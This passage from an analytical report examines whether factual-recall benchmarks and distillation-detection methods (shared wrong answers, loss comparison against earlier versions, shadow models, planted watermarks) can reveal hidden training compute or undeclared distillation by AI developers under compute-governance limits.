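A score at the very bottom of the band is only 1.6 times as likely if the developer distilled the model as if the developer did not, which would raise a 50% probability of distillation to 61%. Recall gives stronger evidence about a long hidden pretraining run. A score exactly on the line is about one-eighth as likely if the developer secretly used ten times the tokens, provided the extra text had the same mix as the rest.

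The smallest ratios in the table are unreliable. Real residuals have longer tails than a bell curve. Hunyuan-A13B, for example, falls nearly 18 points below the line and has no known link to a teacher. With longer tails, ratios for a shift as small as 1.5 points would usually move closer to 1. Refusals can also lower a score by 20 points or more and hide the effect of a long training run.

Almost all the evidence for distillation in an open model's profile therefore comes from its strong reasoning, which RL or better data could also explain. Weak recall barely helps to distinguish these three explanations.

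### When the weights are secret

A company that keeps a model's weights secret usually keeps its parameter count secret too, so an investigator has to estimate the size from recall and can't then test whether the model recalls more or less than its size predicts. Estimating training compute from size also requires guessing the number of pretraining tokens and the number of parameters active on each token.

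Suppose a closed model scores 72% on IKP, which corresponds to about a trillion parameters, and its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

if the model is dense: 6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

if 32 billion parameters are active: 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The two figures differ by a factor of about 30, although the recall score and number of tokens are the same. The European threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP, lies between them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites a stricter 2025 proposal to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP internationally. Both versions of the model would exceed that limit.

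Uncertainty about size and token count widens the range much further. The 90% band for a score of 72% runs from about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion parameters. The token count could plausibly be from 15 trillion, which Meta used for Llama 3 8B, to about 60 trillion, which gpt-oss-120b's chip hours would allow. A sparse model at the low end of both ranges would have taken about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and a dense one at the high end about 1.2 × 10²⁷, more than a thousand times as much. Few real models would be at either extreme, but the range covers nearly any figure a developer might declare.

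These estimates also leave out RL. Further training in the same proportions as Cursor's would raise the sparse model's total to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the European threshold, but might hardly change its recall.

Recall is more useful when a developer has declared a size. If a company said its closed model had 100 billion parameters and the model scored 72%, it would be 16 points above the line, twice the usual margin. The most likely explanation would be that the model is larger than declared. The company might also have let the model search the web or trained it on the questions. An unusual training recipe is possible too, since DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose parameter count is public, scores nearly 12 points above the line. Even if the model did have a trillion parameters, its training compute would still be unknown, because a sparse model of that size could have taken less compute to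 train than a dense model with 100 billion.

### Hidden RL and distillation look alike

Hidden RL and distillation after pretraining both mainly improve reasoning and add few facts. Two pairs of models in IKP's appendix show how similar their effects on recall can be. DeepSeek made R1 by applying RL to V3's base model, and R1 scored 70.3% against V3's 68.8%, a gain of 1.5 points. Llama 3.3 70B gained 0.4 points when DeepSeek trained it on R1's solutions. The two gains differ by about a point, which is far too little to identify the method.

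RL might still affect how well a model retrieves facts it has stored. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of Qwen2.5-32B on multiple-choice questions about medical codes. Answering directly, the base model got 22.1% right, the version distilled from R1 37.5%, the ordinary instruction-tuned version 37.9% and the reasoning version 48.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that RL teaches a model to search its memory. To identify code 57.95, for example, the reasoning model first recalls the chapter and then the range of codes that contains it. They found that in 40 wrong answers, the distilled model usually wrote words such as "wait", as if checking itself, but never changed its first guess.

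A retrieval test might separate distilled models from models trained with RL if distilled models generally retrieved facts less well, but the evidence that they do is thin. Zhang and colleagues point out that comparisons between released models don't isolate the effect of RL, because the developers may have combined several kinds of training. The reasoning version is probably QwQ-32B, which also beat the R1-distilled Qwen by 4 points on IKP, so the two results may come from the same pair of models. When the researchers told the models to work through the hierarchy of codes, the gap between the reasoning and distilled versions shrank from 10.7 points to 5.8. A developer could also distill first and run RL afterward, as Sina Weibo did with VibeThinker, and the distilled model might then learn to search its memory too.

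Controlled experiments give better evidence that RL can improve recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, rewarding correct answers to factual questions, and tested them on facts that weren't in the training set. Accuracy on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA (a test of facts about less popular people and things) rose by about 10 points on average. Llama 3.1 8B went from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA, which is much harder, each model's accuracy changed by less than a point.

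Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers per question from each model before RL. Where the right answer had appeared at least 65 times but wasn't the model's first choice, RL corrected the answer to about 84% of the questions. Where the right answer had never appeared, RL corrected only 6% to 13%. RL therefore mostly brought out answers the model could already produce, which would raise scores on common facts much more than on very obscure ones.

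Hidden RL aimed at mathematics and code would probably improve recall less than RL aimed at factual answers. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that four reasoning models reasoned better about factual questions when a prompt explicitly told them to think step by step. RL aimed at factual answers could mislead an investigator, because the model's better recall of common facts would look like the result of a longer pretraining run.

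How a model behaves when it doesn't know an answer is no better evidence of how it was trained. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes student models that picked up overconfidence from their teachers and gave confident wrong answers when they lacked the knowledge. That would fit the R1-distilled Llama, which declined far fewer questions than the original Llama. But the paper attributes the teachers' overconfidence to RL, so a developer's own RL could make a model overconfident without any teacher.

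### An undeclared teacher

Even a correct finding of distillation does not rule out hidden compute, because the teacher may be the developer's own undeclared model. Suppose a company secretly trains a large model with 10²⁶ FLOP, uses it as the teacher for a dense student with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, and releases only the student. It declares 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is accurate for the student, and the European rules don't count the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. The student reasons very well and recalls about as many facts as other models of its size. An investigator could correctly conclude from this profile that the company distilled the student, and still miss the hidden training run.

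Training a large model to teach smaller ones is normal practice. Meta openly used Behemoth to teach the smaller Llama 4 models, and He and colleagues note that developers of leading models increasingly use post-trained models as teachers. A company evading a compute limit would depart from normal practice only by not disclosing the teacher.

Lu and Liu's results suggest that the student's gain is also a poor guide to the teacher's strength. Training a developer's own teacher could therefore have taken many times the declared compute, or almost no compute beyond the declared amount.

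Distillation from a rival is much easier to fit under a compute limit. Training a student with 32 billion active parameters for one pass on the roughly 23 billion tokens that Moonshot allegedly collected from Anthropic would take only about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The proposal cited by Rahman would also ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, but even 20 passes would stay below that. An inspector enforcing such a limit might care more about whether the teacher was a rival's model or a secret one than about whether there was a teacher at all. Evidence that the teacher belonged to another company would make a secret teacher less likely but wouldn't rule one out, because a developer can use several.

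### A reference model from the same developer

Much of the scatter around the IKP line comes from differences between companies, such as their choice of training text and how readily their models refuse. Comparing a suspect model with others from the same company removes some of this scatter. For example, IKP's appendix covers eight GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose published sizes range from 30 billion to 754 billion parameters. All eight score above the line, by 1.9 to 7.5 points and 4.3 on average. A new GLM model exactly on the line would be about average among all models but below Z.ai's usual score for its size.

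The standard deviation among the eight is about 2.4 points, half that of models in general. With this figure in the earlier calculation, a GLM model at the bottom of Z.ai's own 90% band would be about 2.3 times as likely to have its score if Z.ai had distilled it as if it had not, up from 1.6 times. This is still weak evidence, and eight models are too few to estimate the standard deviation well.

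Other companies are less consistent. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B is about 7 points below the line, while its later Qwen3.5-35B is about 6 above. A reference model should therefore come from the same generation as well as the same company. Moonshot's four K2 models with about a trillion parameters, the obvious references for K3, range from 2.7 points below the line to 2.3 above it. The highest is K2.5, whose answers helped select the test's questions.

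The best reference would be a copy of the suspect model saved at the end of pretraining. Comparing the two would show how much of the model's reasoning skill came from later training, and whether that training had changed its recall. But only the developer can supply such a copy, and the comparison would not show whether the later gains came from a teacher or from RL. Comparing a model with a reference also can't reveal the effects of training that both share. If a company distilled all its models from the same secret teacher, comparing them with one another would not reveal the distillation.

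### How base rates change the verdict

Since the profile hardly favors distillation over hidden RL, the conclusion depends mostly on how likely each was before the profile was considered. The table shows this for two imaginary developers whose models have the same profile of strong reasoning and ordinary recall. Developer A bought a great deal of access to a rival's model and has few chips. Developer B has an unexplained cluster and little access to its rivals' models. The numbers are invented. Each row is a possible main cause of the model's unexpected strength, so the causes don't overlap.

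| Main cause | Chance of this profile | A: before | A: after | B: before | B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a rival | 60% | 60% | 67% | 15% | 19% |
| Hidden RL | 60% | 15% | 17% | 50% | 62% |
| Hidden pretraining on ordinary text | 10% | 5% | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| Better data or methods | 40% | 20% | 15% | 20% | 16% |

Each "after" figure is the "before" figure multiplied by the chance of the profile under that explanation, then rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. After the same test results, distillation is the most likely cause for A and hidden RL is the most likely for B. In both cases the odds between distillation and hidden RL are unchanged, because the two produce the profile equally often. Only hidden pretraining on ordinary text becomes much less likely.

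These starting probabilities have to be estimated from evidence outside the model, such as account records, chip shipments or power use, and some of that evidence comes from companies with an interest in the outcome. The base rate for distillation is probably high and rising. If nine developers in ten now use a teacher at some stage, an investigator who finds signs of one has learned little. The investigator also can't tell from reasoning and recall scores how much of the model's strength came from the teacher and how much from hidden compute.

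## Tests that look for the teacher directly

Besides ways of reasoning, a model trained on a teacher's text can copy the teacher's wording, its habits with symbols and some of its mistakes. RL on a developer's own problems would be unlikely to produce these traces, so several recent tests that look for them might separate distillation from hidden RL where a capability profile can't. Some tests need only the model's answers, while others need its token probabilities, an earlier version of the model, or preparation by the teacher's owner before any distillation.

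### Shared wrong answers

The test that is easiest to run uses the same obscure questions as the size estimates. If two models both name the wrong sea for a small river, and it is the same wrong sea, they may have learned it from the same place. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measures this with hallucination similarity. Li took the 400 questions in grades five and six, kept those that two models had both answered wrongly, leaving out refusals, and calculated

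hallucination similarity = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both answered wrongly

Unrelated models rarely give the same wrong answer. Among pairs from different companies with at least ten shared failures, the median similarity was zero and the mean was 0.02. GPT-5 and GPT-5-pro, which probably share a base model, reached 0.56. Li treats two models as the same underlying model if their similarity is at least 0.30 and their correct answers overlap heavily. He takes a value between 0.10 and 0.30 as a sign of a common ancestor, through further training or distillation. Below 0.10, the models appear to have been trained separately.

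Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies. More than 100 pairs had a similarity of at least 0.20 and ten or more shared failures. The table shows a few of them, along with pairs known or likely to be related.

| Pair | Relationship | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5-pro | Probably the same base | 41 | 23 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 | Successive versions | 49 | 25 | 0.51 |
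| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Llama 3.3 70B | Student and its base | 35 | 4 | 0.11 |
| Nemotron-70B, Llama 3.1 70B | Fine-tuned model and its base | 12 | 1 | 0.08 |
| ERNIE 4.5, Llama 3 70B | Different companies | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 | Different companies | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, Grok 4 | Different companies | 21 | 8 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-pro, Kimi K2.6 | Different companies | 22 | 7 | 0.32 |

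Li considers the pairings of GPT-5 with Grok 4 and GPT-5-pro with Kimi K2.6 worth following up, but says they share too few failures to rule out an innocent explanation. He gives more weight to cases where one model resembled several others. ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, resembled four models from different developers, which he thinks fits training on several models' outputs. Llama 3.1 70B resembled so many models that he suspects text it generated had spread through synthetic datasets used by many companies.

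Luck explains only the weakest flags. If each shared failure had a 2% chance of matching, two unrelated models with ten shared failures would reach 0.20 about once in 60 pairs. Eight matches in 21 shared failures would be almost impossible by luck, even over 14,000 comparisons. The innocent explanations for stronger flags are therefore things the two models share, such as training on the same mistaken web page or public dataset. Flawed questions could also contribute. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error, and Li found wrong official answers when he audited his questions.

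The match between Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 is weak evidence of distillation in the dispute over Moonshot. It rests on four answers, and Opus 4.7 matched GPT-5 about as often, on five of 12.

A low similarity score doesn't rule out distillation either. Of Li's six control pairs with a documented connection, four had ten or more shared failures, and three of those four scored below 0.10. None of the six includes both a distilled model and R1, the teacher that wrote its training text, so the controls mostly test whether models share a base. A distilled model is also likely to score low against its teacher, because the teacher's answers about mathematics and code would pass on few of its errors about obscure facts.

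### Comparing a suspect with an earlier version

Rawat and colleagues look for the teacher's influence in how well the suspect predicts the teacher's writing. An investigator sends public mathematics questions to each candidate teacher and collects the answers, including the step-by-step reasoning. The investigator then measures the loss of two models on each answer. One is the suspect, S, and the other is a reference, R, which should be an earlier model from the same family. The score for a teacher's answer is

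score = loss of R − loss of S

with each loss averaged over the tokens of the answer. The candidate whose answers get the highest scores is the most likely teacher.

The subtraction matters because some text is easy for any model to predict. Suppose the suspect's loss is 0.35 on Llama's answers and 0.60 on R1's, and the earlier version's losses were 0.40 and 0.90. The suspect has improved by only 0.05 on Llama's text but by 0.30 on R1's, which suggests that R1 was the teacher, even though the suspect's losses alone would suggest Llama.

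The researchers tested this on students they had distilled themselves. They trained four small models (1.5 to 4 billion parameters) on about a thousand answers from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics. The table gives the percentage of students for which each method picked the right teacher out of four, where guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B as teacher | Qwen3-8B as teacher | gpt-oss-120b as teacher |
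|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect's loss alone | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspect's loss, adjusted for how compressible the text is | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap in wording | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| Loss compared with an earlier version | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The methods without a reference often succeeded with Llama and mostly failed with the other two. Llama's style may explain this, since all 200 of its answers that the researchers checked used numbered step headings.

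The comparison also worked on released models. It ranked R1 first among ten candidates for all six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and for s1.1-32B, an academic model trained on R1's text, although the researchers didn't know the prompts DeepSeek had used. It succeeded on the small students even when the test questions were about code and the training questions had been about mathematics.

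When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method never identified R1. This is a serious obstacle in the disputed cases, because several companies show customers only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic could run the test with Fable's complete reasoning, but an outsider would have only what the service displays. The investigator also needs the probabilities that the suspected model assigns to text it didn't write. These are simple to get when the weights are public and usually impossible to get through a paid service.

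The choice of reference can also ruin the result. For an instruction-tuned student of gpt-oss-120b, replacing an instruction-tuned reference with the plain base model cut accuracy from 100% to zero. K2.6 is the natural reference for Kimi K3, but comparing the two would miss anything both had learned from Claude. An older reference might be less influenced by Claude but would differ from K3 in many other ways.

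Picking the most likely of several teachers is also easier than deciding whether there was a teacher at all, because one candidate always ranks first. To decide whether there was one, the researchers required the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a set margin on two sets of questions. When they set the margin using students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students, and it never named a wrong teacher when the true one was removed from the list. It detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of the seven trained on Llama.

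The margin didn't work well for teachers it hadn't been calibrated on. When the researchers set it without any students of the teacher under test, then removed that teacher from the candidates, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in five of 19 cases. Any investigation of a new commercial model would have a similar problem, because nobody outside the company would have a set of known students to calibrate with.

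Each controlled student had a single teacher and trained on its text in the last stage. Teachers would be harder to identify if a developer used several of them, continued with RL, or had a second model rewrite the first one's answers. The researchers don't know which model their method would name after a rewrite. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes *SCOUT*, a method aimed at part of this problem. SCOUT tries to identify the teacher of a model that has since trained further, using only text from that model and from the candidate teachers.

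### Findings on QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to three cases where nobody outside the developers knows the answer. They call the results too preliminary for definite conclusions. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

The clearest result is for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. With the November 2024 preview version as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first among the candidate teachers on both sets of questions, well ahead of the next. R1 came out in January 2025 and the final QwQ-32B in March, so Alibaba could have trained on R1's text in between.

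QwQ beat the R1-distilled Qwen model on IKP, and probably on medical codes too. These results are part of the evidence that RL improves recall, but QwQ may also have learned from R1, which would weaken that evidence.

For DeepSeek-R1, the method ranked OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview near the top. This is weaker evidence because the reference, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, was a much smaller and older model. The researchers added a second test for o1 because it uses unusually many special characters. They replaced each special character in o1's text with a plain code and measured how much worse a model then predicted the text, relative to its reference. Four students they had trained on o1's outputs showed gaps of 0.057 to 0.073. Models unlikely to have learned from o1 mostly had gaps near zero, though Google's Gemma 3 12B reached 0.037. DeepSeek-R1's gap was 0.94.

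A gap 13 times as large as that of any known student of o1 is hard to interpret as a simple sign of distillation. Part of it may come from the old reference model. The choice of reference model also affected the gap for gpt-oss-120b, which was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and 0.32 with the closely related gpt-oss-20b. Rawat and colleagues treat the character test as a cue, not as proof.

They had no suitable reference for the gpt-oss models, so they used GPT-2 XL. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. o1 ranked low, but OpenAI hides its original reasoning, which would lower its score even if it had been the teacher. R1 and QwQ may carry traces of o1, so the method can't show whether OpenAI used its own model or somebody else's as the teacher. The gpt-oss models' ordinary recall for their size doesn't help decide this either.

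### Shadow models

A high score is hard to interpret without knowing how often undistilled models get one. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, estimate this by training their own distilled and undistilled models, which they call shadow models. They make many copies of the same base model, then train half on the teacher's step-by-step reasoning and half on reference answers to the same questions. The copies trained on reference answers show how a model behaves when it has seen similar problems but not the teacher's solutions.

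The auditor then measures how closely every copy, and the suspect, predicts the teacher's reasoning. One measure is the probability a model gives to the teacher's tokens. Another, for suspects whose probabilities are hidden, is how often the model's own first choice matches the teacher's next token. For each question, the auditor calculates

evidence = log (likelihood of the suspect's value among distilled copies / likelihood among independent copies)

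and adds up the results over all the questions. Ranking the suspect's total against those of the independent copies gives a p-value, the estimated chance that an undistilled model would score as high:

p = (1 + independent copies that score at least as high) / (number of independent copies + 1)

Chen and Du used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the base for all the other models, with 500 questions and 50 copies of each kind of model. On a single question, the measures ranked a distilled model above an independent one only 64% to 67% of the time. Over all 500 questions, the two groups separated completely, and the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one at a significance level of 0.02.

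With 50 independent copies, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, however strong the evidence. With five copies the minimum is 0.17, and a p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 copies. Making that many may be practical for a model with 3 billion parameters but hardly for one with hundreds of billions. An auditor who tested 50 independently trained models at the 0.02 level would expect to wrongly accuse about one of them.

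The researchers also tried to evade their own test by training suspects on paraphrased reasoning. The totals fell, and fell further when a different model did the paraphrasing, but the test still flagged every suspect at the 0.05 level. Training the distilled copies on paraphrased text as well restored a clear separation.

Chen and Du assume that the suspect was trained on the audit questions and with the same procedure as the shadow models. The first condition could hold if the teacher's owner has logs of the suspect's requests, as Anthropic says it does, but the second would be difficult to establish for a commercial model. The independent copies also represent only one kind of innocent training. A suspect that learned from a different teacher, or through RL, might predict the teacher's reasoning better than those copies do. An auditor would also need shadow models trained with RL to distinguish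 distillation from hidden RL, which would cost much more.

### Working from the student's weights

The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) needs the student's weights and ordinary access to the candidate teachers, but no training data or earlier version of the student. It uses the weights to generate inputs on which the student is confident, gives the same inputs to each candidate, and picks as the teacher the candidate whose outputs are closest to the student's.

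Shi and colleagues have tested this method only on image models. With 100 generated images, it picked the right teacher for 87% to 89% of image classifiers on one dataset with four candidate teachers, and for 75% to 79% on a harder dataset with three. For ten released text-to-image models, one version of the method was right every time once it had 50 inputs. They leave language models for future work, and part of their procedure for classifiers relies on statistics that image networks store in their weights.

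Detection became unreliable when imitation made up less than half of the training loss, and some students were no closer to their teacher than to an independently trained model. The language models trained by He and colleagues gained much of their reasoning skill with imitation at exactly half of the loss, so a version of the test for language models might not reliably detect students that had benefited considerably from imitation.

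### Fingerprints that the owner plants

A teacher's owner can make detection easier by watermarking its output. In the usual scheme, a secret key and the previous few tokens determine a "green" half of the vocabulary, which changes at every step. The teacher is made slightly more likely to choose green tokens. A student that trains on enough of this text also chooses them more often, while an unrelated model chooses them about half the time.

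Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, test a student by measuring its average probability of choosing a green token, g, over n different contexts. A cautious p-value is then

p = exp(−2n × (g − 0.5)²)

If a student chose green tokens 52% of the time, p would be about 0.0003 over 10,000 contexts but 0.45 over 1,000. The owner needs the key and enough answers from the student, but not the student's weights, an earlier version of the student or a list of rival candidates.

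Marking the text makes the teacher worse, because it sometimes has to pass over the best word. Xu, Robey and colleagues reduce this loss by using a small stand-in model to predict which changes a student would learn most readily. Their method mainly favors green tokens to which the stand-in already gives high probability, rather than favoring all green tokens equally. They compared it with the usual scheme at settings where the teacher did about equally well at school mathematics, solving 67% of problems with the new method and 66% with the usual one. In the hardest condition, the student was unlike the stand-in and the student's probabilities were hidden. The new method detected 55 of 100 students in that condition and flagged none of 100 unmarked ones. The usual scheme detected 24.

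The teacher solved about 80% of the problems when the marking was weaker, so marking strongly enough for this level of detection lowers the teacher's accuracy. A company would probably mark only its answers to customers it already suspected, but the signal weakened as the marked share of the training text fell. A distiller can also lower that share by mixing in other text, and Rawat and colleagues cite evidence that further training often weakens or removes such marks.

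Later papers report stronger results. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested 1,200 students from 24 model designs and detected 45% of them at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, compared with 1.3% for a baseline method. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) plants the mark in sparse models. After a Llama model had trained on 40,000 marked answers, the test flagged 79% to 81% of its texts, compared with 1.3% to 1.4% of texts from students trained on unmarked answers.

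A third party still has to trust that the owner chose the key before seeing the student. Otherwise the p-value is not valid, because an owner who tried thousands of keys would eventually find one that fitted a model not trained on the teacher's output. Depositing the key with a neutral body beforehand would solve this.

### Adding a test result to a profile

The best of these tests provide much stronger evidence than factual recall. A text flagged by the method in *WoE Wrote It?* was about 60 times as likely to come from a student trained on marked answers as from one trained on unmarked answers. Weak recall at the bottom of the normal range favored distillation by a ratio of only 1.6. Comparison with an earlier version falls in between. With a teacher that wasn't used for calibration, the comparison detected 13 of 19 students when the true teacher was among the candidates and gave false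 positives for five of 19 when it wasn't, a ratio of about 2.6.

The ratio of 60 compares students of the marked teacher with models that never saw its marked text, so it can't be used to weigh distillation against hidden RL. For the imaginary Developer B, with its unexplained cluster, the profile left hidden RL about three times as likely as distillation, and multiplying by 60 would wrongly make distillation about 18 times as likely as hidden RL. Developer B could have used a rival's answers in a small part of its training and also done a huge undeclared RL run, and the test would probably still come out positive.

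In one experiment, Rawat and colleagues identified the right teacher after a student had trained on only 32 of the teacher's answers, which could hardly account for a large gain in ability. The strength of the signal is also not a safe measure of the amount of distillation, since the researchers found that it depended far more on which teacher had written the text than on which student had learned from it.

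A positive result is still useful when the teacher appears to be a rival's model. It supports one explanation for strong reasoning that doesn't require a large undeclared training run, and it gives an inspector a reason to ask the developer for its training data. If the developer denied using the rival's model, the result would also cast doubt on its other declarations, including those about compute.

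A negative result is harder to use, because most of these tests can find only teachers that the investigator has thought of and can query. When Rawat and colleagues removed R1 from the list of candidates, their test found no teacher for any of the seven models trained on R1's text. This avoids false accusations, but the test would also miss a developer's unreleased teacher, because that teacher would not be on the list. Planted fingerprints would probably not reveal it either, since a developer hiding its own teacher has no reason to mark the text or hand over the key. A model whose developer used a rival's model only to grade answers, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did, might also go undetected by all of these tests.
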